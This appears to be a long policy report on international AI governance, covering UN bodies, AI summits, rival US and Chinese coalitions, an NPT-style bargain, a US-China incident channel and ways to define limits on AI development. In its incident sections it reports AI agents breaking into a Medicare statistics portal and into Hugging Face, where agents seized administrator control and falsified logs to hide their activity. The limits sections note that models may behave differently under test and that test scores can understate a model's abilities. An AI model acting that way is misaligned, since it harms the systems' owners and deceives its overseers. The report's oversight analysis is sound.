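The most far-reaching proposals in the UN discussion come from a report that no government has adopted. In May 2025 a panel of experts led by the futurist Jerome Glenn delivered *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents. The panel included Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The report called for a special session of the Assembly on AGI, which would consider a global observatory to track progress, a system for certifying safe AGI, a framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency. The Council has no power to carry out these proposals.

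The two bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025 are more limited. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve as individuals. They summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others compare experience, and its co-chairs write a summary. Neither body's mandate covers military AI, and neither can negotiate a treaty or inspect a developer.

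The United States opposed even the UN's scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel warned in its first report that current safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to the Canadian research institute IISD. Chatham House reported that the first UN Dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July, drew attention to the widening technological gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. For many governments that gap is a more immediate concern than superintelligence.

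The Security Council could do more, because its decisions can bind all UN member states. On 23 September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed it on AI. The Associated Press headlined its report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). The briefing imposed no obligations, but it put the two executives' warnings before all five governments with a veto.

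A majority of the General Assembly could also start treaty talks without the leading AI states. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. Supporters argue that it makes the weapons less acceptable, but no state has given up a warhead because of it. Similarly, a superintelligence ban would probably not restrain the United States and China if they did not join.

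### How the AI summits lost interest in extreme risk

Since 2023, a separate series of summits has brought governments and AI companies together. Each host sets the agenda, and governments choose whether to sign the resulting statement.

| Summit | Who signed | Treatment of extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | The main subject |
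| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU at leader level, 27 and the EU at ministerial level, and 16 companies; China signed neither government text | Most specific, with promised risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Marginal |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the US and China | Marginal |

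In Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, went further than the general warning in the Bletchley Declaration. They promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. But each company set its own limit, and nobody could enforce it.

The Paris summit shifted attention to jobs, investment and wider access. The United States and Britain declined to sign its statement for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against paralyzing the technology with regulation, while Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal enough with national security. The New Delhi declaration regained both governments' support with voluntary measures on access and cooperation. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*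 describes the United States as accepting only voluntary coordination.

The number of signatures roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while attention to catastrophic risk shrank. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a "clear move away from governance and safety" toward innovation and national AI champions, and notes that safety researchers increasingly meet at events outside the official program. The trend could reverse, because it partly reflects each host's priorities. Switzerland hosts the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and could put extreme risk back on the agenda months before the G20 meets in Manchester.

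### Two blocs

China and the United States are also building organizations of their own. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more signed on 31 July, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua.

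The ministry doesn't name all of the first 29 signatories. Supercar Blondie, a car and lifestyle site, gives a full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, which fits the regional totals in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If the list is right, five G20 countries signed: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. No major Western democracy signed, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* points out.

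WAICO's purposes include safety, but it mainly promises poorer countries access to AI, infrastructure and training. Xi would have a receptive audience there for a US-China agreement, though WAICO is a poor place to negotiate one because the United States is not part of it.

The American counterpart, Pax Silica, is a State Department initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI among friendly countries. The signatories of its December 2025 declaration include Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. None of these countries is among WAICO's first 29 signatories. Pax Silica has no rules on how capable a model may be, but it includes several countries whose cooperation would be needed to limit computing power.

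### What middle powers could do alone

Middle powers have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies produce much of the memory those chips need, and Japanese companies supply essential materials. If these countries acted together, they could slow both American and Chinese developers.

The most ambitious plan of this kind is *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, some of whom work for an organization that campaigns against superintelligence. The paper proposes that middle powers first agree among themselves to prevent superintelligence, then use trade restrictions and other measures to draw in the superpowers. A similar approach worked for the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.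 The protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

The pressure would be much harder to apply here. The United States supported the Montreal Protocol, but it would be a target of this plan. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defense, and ASML's machines contain American parts that Washington can control. The supplier countries would also have to give up a large share of a profitable export. Middle powers are more likely to succeed by drafting standards, offering neutral inspectors and hosting talks, as Britain hopes to do. The threat to withhold supplies would be more useful for supporting a US-China deal than for forcing one.

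### The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual precedent for an agreement between states that have a dangerous technology and states that don't. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Non-nuclear states then won stronger promises on disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

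Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that test. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states gave up the right to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to international inspections of their civilian nuclear material. The nuclear states promised not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. All parties kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to share equipment and knowledge for it agreed to do so. In Article VI, all parties also promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline. Many non-nuclear states wanted a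 guarantee against nuclear attack, but they got only separate statements outside the treaty.

Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though France and China waited until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and all three built nuclear weapons. India objected that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

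Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason there are so few, since American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. The treaty's promise of disarmament has been less successful. Arsenals are far smaller than in the 1980s, mostly because of separate deals between Washington and Moscow, but all five nuclear states recognized by the treaty still have them.

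### Whether an AGI treaty could offer the same exchange

Part of the bargain would transfer quite well to AI. Countries without frontier developers could promise not to train models above an agreed limit in exchange for access to advanced AI for medicine and industry, help with computing power and a voice in setting the rules. Most couldn't afford to train such models anyway, so they would give up little. The 38 governments that joined WAICO evidently see some value in an offer of access.

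Access to AI models would be less dependable than access to nuclear technology under the NPT. Suppliers can hand over uranium for a typical power reactor because it is too weakly enriched for a bomb and inspectors can check that it stays in civilian use. A model that can design medicines may also be able to design pathogens, and anyone with a copy can try both. Suppliers would therefore want to keep the model on their own computers and sell access, which they could cut off during a dispute. A country that had given up its own program might reasonably ask for several suppliers, or for an international body to run the service.

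The leading states would also have to make a much stronger promise of restraint than the one in Article VI of the NPT, which only requires parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. The NPT could reduce the danger of nuclear war while five countries kept their weapons, because every additional nuclear state added to the risk. But a single developer losing control of a superintelligence could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A treaty that stopped Brazil and Indonesia from building one but left the United States and China free to do so would miss the two most likely sources of the danger.

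No state has AGI, so a treaty signed now could apply the same limit to everyone, which would answer India's objection. But the timing also makes the exchange harder to sell to the United States and China. The five nuclear states could accept the NPT easily because they kept the weapons they already had. The United States and China would be giving up something they still hope to get, and no promise by Brazil or Indonesia could compensate either of them for that; only the other's restraint could. An NPT-style exchange therefore works best later, once the two have limited themselves and want other countries to accept the same limit.

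### Which forum suits which commitment

A good rule is to start with the smallest group that includes every state whose refusal would make the commitment useless, then let other states join. The starting group grows as the commitment gets more demanding.

Exchanging information requires only two governments. The United States and China can warn each other of incidents without other countries' permission, and allies can run their own channels in parallel. The UN panel is the natural place for scientific findings that every country should be able to trust.

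The G20 is a suitable forum for common rules for developers, because a rule on incident reports or outside testing is still useful even if one member applies it badly. If the United States blocks a compact in Manchester, Britain and other willing states could adopt the same rules for any model sold in their markets.

A common limit on development has to start with the United States and China, because either country could defeat it alone. Starting at the UN would give many other governments a say before these two had agreed on anything. The countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking equipment should join early. The G20 could then endorse the limit, and a treaty open to all UN members could offer access to AI in return for accepting the limit.

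Common ownership also requires both countries to take part from the start, but a company owned by two superpowers would frighten other states. It would need a founding treaty that gave them a real share of control, and no existing forum has the authority to run the company.

The smallest useful group of countries grows as the technology spreads. If 20 countries can afford to train a dangerous model, a limit between the US and China will no longer be enough, and the group will need to look more like the G20.

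## First commitments: incident warnings, human control of weapons and shared testing

An incident channel, a promise to keep weapons under human control and an exchange of testing methods are all confidence-building measures. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification. Washington and Beijing have announced the channel but have published very little about how it would work.

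### How a warning would travel

A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident itself. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule. A bill on incident reporting has stalled in Congress, and the White House's agreement with AI companies neither sets deadlines nor requires them to tell regulators, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the country's best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models.

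The US and Chinese governments have both started work on incident warnings. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced on 4 October, has 120 days to make recommendations and is likely to review incident reporting, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. Chinese guidelines from the same month call for risk warnings and emergency response, but leave agencies to write the rules.

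Next, the two governments need a threshold for telling each other. The proposals so far differ a lot:

- Triolo suggests a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
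- The American proposal covers incidents that could affect national security, according to AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).
- Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would require danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

Triolo's threshold could produce too many messages. By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A threshold based on harm would miss intrusions that do little damage but look like espionage. A reasonable compromise would cover any entry into the other state's government, military or essential services, but only serious harm elsewhere.

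The message can be short. Karson and Koh want a standard template and would limit the channel to technical facts, leaving out intelligence exchange and arguments about blame. The first message might state which system the AI entered and when, whether the AI is still active, what the sender has done to stop it, and whom to call. It doesn't need to describe the model's other abilities.

Some secrets are harder to protect in an incident warning. The recipient has to know how the AI got in to fix the security flaw, but the sender's intelligence service may have wanted to keep exploiting that flaw. The recipient may also not want its own weakness made public. Triolo thinks how long the warning channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information, so the two sides should agree in advance on who may see a message and when either may publish it.

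Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department receive the messages for the United States, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In China, the Foreign Ministry could receive them with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes interrupt military contacts more easily. Triolo would add dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

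Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that the leaders might then have only minutes to judge whether the other government was attacking. Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but the victim may be unable to tell them apart, and an attacker could use the channel to claim that an attack was an accident. A warning is therefore more credible if it includes something the recipient can check, such as the addresses the agent is using, or if the sender visibly shuts the agent down.

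### The Medicare portal as a trial run

On 18 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

The table compares what happened with an invented set of deadlines. After noticing an incident, a developer has 24 hours to tell its own government, which then has another 24 hours to warn the other state. That state must acknowledge the warning within an hour, then isolate the system and tell its leaders within a day. The developer's deadline matches the one for an early warning in the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. The actual dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses documents tabled in the Australian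 parliament.

| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the intrusion | 18 June, if monitoring works | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells Washington | 13 August | No federal law required it |
| Washington warns Canberra | 14 August | OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address on 10 September |
| Canberra acknowledges | 14 August | Staff first saw the email on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
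| Canberra takes the portal offline | 15 August | 15 September |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 15 August | 19 September |

The email was quite good. It explained how the model had got in and what it had read, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that it went to an inbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. A channel with known senders and someone on duty around the clock would have fixed both problems cheaply.

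OpenAI's delay is harder to fix. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). A reporting law should therefore count its deadline from when a developer has reason to suspect an incident, even if the developer is still investigating.

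Up to 55 of the 84 days between the intrusion and the email passed before OpenAI noticed anything. Perfect compliance with the invented deadlines would have cut the remaining 29 days to two, but would not have made OpenAI notice sooner. To shorten that first delay, developers have to watch their agents more closely while they run.

It's also unclear whether this incident would have triggered a warning. Triolo's threshold covers it, but the thresholds proposed by Chan and by Karson and Koh probably don't, and the Australian agency rated the impact as low. Australia and the United States are allies, so Australian officials had little reason to suspect an American attack. If the same agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's server, Chinese officials might well have suspected one.

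### Hugging Face and the need to ask questions

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. The agents gained administrator control over several of the platform's computing clusters in under 13 hours, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the software developer Willison.

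Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. That day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was affected by a problem OpenAI was investigating. OpenAI realized that both companies were dealing with the same incident only on 20 July, when it asked for help revoking stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

In this case the victim knew about the attack before the developer knew its own agents were responsible. The channel Bessent described in November is for incidents with a country's own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, so it would have produced no warning until 20 July. The channel should also let a victim ask whether an attack comes from the other country's AI, and require that country to answer by a deadline, even if only to say it doesn't know yet.

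The invented 24-hour deadline would also be too long for an attack that takes 13 hours. While an agent is still active, the developer should call its government at once and the government should pass the warning on by phone, with the written message to follow.

### Earlier hotlines and warnings

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. They chose a teletype link because written messages left more time for translation and thought than a telephone call. Its first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

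The line was less useful when one side did not want to be candid. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by setting rules for how ships behaved. Captains had to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks. American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review incidents. By most accounts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 soon after the agreement. Deliberate confrontation didn't end. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union. But the annual meetings let officers who knew the subject complain to each other without waiting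 for a summit.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the nearest precedent for requiring states to warn others about accidents on their own territory. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced it only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments finished the convention within five months. It requires a state to give prompt notice of an accident that may spread significant radiation across borders, and to report its time, place and nature.

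Notification still depends on the state where the accident happened admitting it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source and no government gave notice under the convention. Other European states could at least detect the cloud themselves, whereas an AI agent that copies itself to a rented server may leave no trace that a neighboring state can measure.

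Another model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in September 1987. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks the United States and China could model an AI channel on the centers if they avoid the centers' limitations. The centers run around the clock, and for decades they mostly exchanged routine notices required by arms control treaties, so the staff knew the procedure and had no reason to be alarmed by a message from the other side.

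### Getting Beijing to answer

The United States and China have had crisis lines for years. According to Karson and Koh, American calls went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. China also left the military line unused during the 2022 crisis over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan and during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. Even when relations are good, a call on that line requires 48 hours' notice.

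One common explanation is that Beijing thinks a reliable line would make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Another is that no duty officer wants to speak before the leadership has settled on a position. The first reason applies less to AI accidents, because a Chinese ministry whose network is under attack needs information from the United States. But duty officers would be just as reluctant to speak during an AI accident, so Karson and Koh want messages to reach technical staff without first going up the political chain.

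Regular use of the line would help too. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking", and a weekly test message would be an easy way to form one. If one side repeatedly failed to reply, the other would also learn, well before an emergency, that it couldn't count on the line.

### What "human control" covers

The strength of a promise about AI in weapons depends heavily on its verb. The table compares three wordings that governments or officials have used, along with a stricter one.

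| Wording | What it covers | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lima, 2024) | The order to use a nuclear weapon | An AI system that tells leaders an attack is under way |
| A "human in the loop" (US nuclear policy, 2022) | That order, and the actions critical to informing it and carrying it out | Autonomous conventional weapons and cyberattacks |
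| A human "involved" in major operations (Bessent, 2026) | The launch of a large operation | AI that picks the targets once the operation has begun |
| A human "authorizes" each attack (a stricter option) | Every attack, which an officer must approve beforehand | Approval without real scrutiny |

The 2022 wording comes from the US Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France adopted versions of it that year, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The word "informing" matters because a president could personally decide to launch a strike but base that decision on a false AI warning. The Lima text, which the United States spent a couple of years pursuing, doesn't mention information.

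A reported incident illustrates the gap, although the account comes from a news aggregator and needs better confirmation. According to HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, an American analyst's chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear materials, and American aircraft were already in the air to intercept it when someone caught the mistake. If the account is right, people were involved throughout, so Bessent's wording would have made no difference.

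The stricter wording is difficult too, because both navies would demand an exemption for defense. Warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, since a person would react too slowly. Negotiators would have to define the limits of any exemption, and a drone that attacks a launcher before it fires could also count as defensive.

Like the Lima pledge, most such promises are easy to make because they change little about what an army already does. They are hard to check because the difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one may be a software setting. The army that made the promise holds the records of who approved what, and showing them to a rival would reveal how it fights. Even a signed order is weak evidence of human control, because if an AI system proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has only 36 seconds to review each.

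Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on it unless rules define which decisions stay with people. He also said there were still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war. The US and Chinese militaries could begin by developing those scenarios, then list the decisions to reserve for people. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* mentions experts' suggestions for such a list, including putting nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks.

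A pledge that nobody can check may still do some good. An officer who objects to automating a launch procedure can point to it, and a later government has to either renounce it openly or keep it. A speaker on the legal website Lawfare said that, as far as is known, Trump hasn't rescinded the Lima pledge.

### Comparing tests without giving away secrets

The exchange on testing that Bessent expects could be extensive, because much of what evaluators know is about testing methods and reveals nothing about any particular model.

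Two governments could, for example, agree on how many test runs a safety claim requires without showing each other their results. If a model takes no dangerous action in 100 test runs, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 1,000 runs without one, the upper limit is about 0.3 percent. But OpenAI's search for incidents covered "billions" of runs, and a failure that happens once in a million runs would happen about 1,000 times in a billion.

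They could also compare ways to keep an agent inside its test environment, to notice when a model suspects a test, and to grade answers consistently. They should probably hold back the questions they use to test whether models help with biological weapons, the scores of unreleased models, and any working method of breaking a model's safeguards. A detailed test for hacking ability is a borderline case, since a developer could train a model on it.

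Existing AI safety institutes have some experience of shared testing. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. An international network of institutes, founded in November 2024 without China, has run joint exercises in which several members test the same models. One purpose is to find out why competent teams get different scores, which can depend on how they phrase a prompt or how many attempts they allow.

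Washington and Beijing could copy this with a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already public. Both sides would run the same harmless test on their own computers and then compare procedures, without learning anything about each other's best systems. The exercise would have to be more than a contest between the two countries. Chinese testers may expect one, because in 2025 the American center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in which it stressed how far they lagged behind American ones.

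### Whether small steps crowd out limits

A critic could fairly object that these commitments let leaders look responsible while the race goes on. A president could point to a hotline to assure worried voters that the problem is being handled. Warnings also arrive after something has gone wrong, and if a superintelligence escaped control, a warning might not help anyone.

The usual reply is that limits need people and procedures that don't exist yet. A country can't keep a promise about its developers if it doesn't know what they are doing, so a law on incident reporting helps with both warnings and later limits. Inspectors will need test methods that both sides trust, and negotiators will need counterparts who understand them.

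The Cold War record partly supports this reply, since in three cases a small step did not take the place of a large one. The hotline came less than two months before the partial test ban. The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the first limits on long-range missiles were signed a day apart in May 1972. The risk reduction centers preceded the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by three months and then carried its notifications.

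The small steps may not have caused the large ones, since the same thaw could explain both. The US-China record is less encouraging. The two governments have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military line since 2008, but no arms control treaty has followed. Small steps seem to help leaders who already want limits but do little to persuade others.

For now, the alternative to a modest deal is probably no deal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If that is right, an incident channel wouldn't take the place of a stronger agreement, and a government that wants limits on AI should accept the channel as long as it doesn't have to give away concessions it will need later. It should push hardest for the parts that limits would also require, starting with a legal duty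 on developers to report incidents, because without that duty governments might have nothing to send through the channel.

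## Defining and agreeing limits on development

A limit on development needs a unit that all the parties can count and a number that they all accept. A treaty could limit the compute used to train a model, the abilities the model shows in tests, or certain activities, such as letting AI do AI research. Compute is the easiest to count, but a limit on it quickly becomes outdated. A sensible treaty would probably use compute to select models for examination and other criteria to determine what to do about them.

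| Limit on | What the parties count | Who can count it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in a training run | The developer, or inspectors who know how many chips ran and for how long | Better methods reach the same ability with fewer operations |
| Measured capability | Scores on agreed tests | Testers with full access to the model | Models outgrow the tests or behave differently in them |
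| Research activity | For example, the days between finishing a model and using it to build the next | People inside the company | AI does more of the work, and human involvement becomes a formality |

### A compute limit in numbers

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Anthropic has proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also have large AI revenues or research budgets, according to The Decoder. The company would review these criteria every year and eventually base them on capability instead of compute, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

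If a treaty set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach it in 100 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they work at 40 percent of that speed. Each chip then does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Together, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

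But developers keep finding methods that need fewer operations for the same result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the historical gain at about threefold a year. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need, again over 100 days, to match the model that first took 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
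|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,070 |
| Sixfold | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 | 134 |

At the sixfold rate, a project that once needed an industrial site would fit into 17 ordinary eight-chip servers.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The sixfold rate lies just above that range. After three years of gains within the range, the number of chips could be anywhere from about 200 to 4,900. The estimate also defines performance as how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can design a pathogen or run a laboratory.

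Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold by itself. The rate may be rising now that AI helps with the research. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR's finding concerns progress in general, but if a threefold efficiency gain took six months instead of a year, efficiency would improve ninefold a year, and after three years about 40 chips would be enough.

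### Compute that a training limit misses

A limit on training compute made more sense when developers spent nearly all of that compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer. An inspector who sees chips running a model may therefore not know whether the output goes to customers or back into training.

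A developer could also take an existing model and improve it in many small runs, each below the limit. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the total computation that contributed to a model, including computation used for its predecessors and for any model that produced its training data.

Compute used to run a finished model can replace some training, because a model often does better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time and a program can recognize a correct answer. Making 60 independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, without further training.

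*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having a mechanism for updating it. Updating is easier in a national law than in a treaty, where every revision could reopen the negotiation. The parties could avoid this by writing into the treaty that the threshold falls by an agreed factor each year unless they all vote to change it. If training became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years to keep out equally capable models.

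### Measured capability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that national legislation block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei does not propose specific levels.

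The US government has already restricted models because of their capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. But that decision applied to the release of an existing model. If the fear is losing control of a superintelligence, blocking its release may be too late, because the developer can still run it internally. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control running models as well as training them.

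Developers could test partly trained versions at intervals and stop well short of the limit. Tests of complex skills are slow and uneven, so a simpler measure would help. In November OpenAI proposed perplexity, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word equals that of a choice among ten equally likely words. Developers can compute it continuously during pretraining. For a treaty, they would all have to use the same text, which none of them had trained on, and correct for the different ways their models divide words. Perplexity would also miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, since a model can get far better at hacking without predicting ordinary prose any better.

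OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Setting such limits would require a scale that measures ability above the human level, where people would struggle to write the test questions or grade the answers.

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a low score doesn't rule it out. A developer who wants to stay under the limit can leave out the tools and instructions that bring out a model's best performance. The model may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test. A treaty based on test scores would therefore need testers who are free to try as hard as the developer would to get the model's best performance.

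In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett show how test results could bind several developers at once. If one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. This would keep the careful developer from falling behind the others. But it would also give every developer a reason not to search hard for failures, so the testing would have to be compulsory.

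### Limits on what researchers do

A treaty could instead forbid a method of development, most obviously recursive self-improvement without any human involvement. Amodei distinguishes this from using AI as an assistant, which most developers already do. He would slow self-improvement by making developers wait before they use a new model to improve the next one.

It is easy to count the days in a waiting period but hard to decide which work is exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts work on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend) and security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post, objects that the company decides what counts as safety work. The same experiment can also both improve safety and advance development. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful for building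 the next model.

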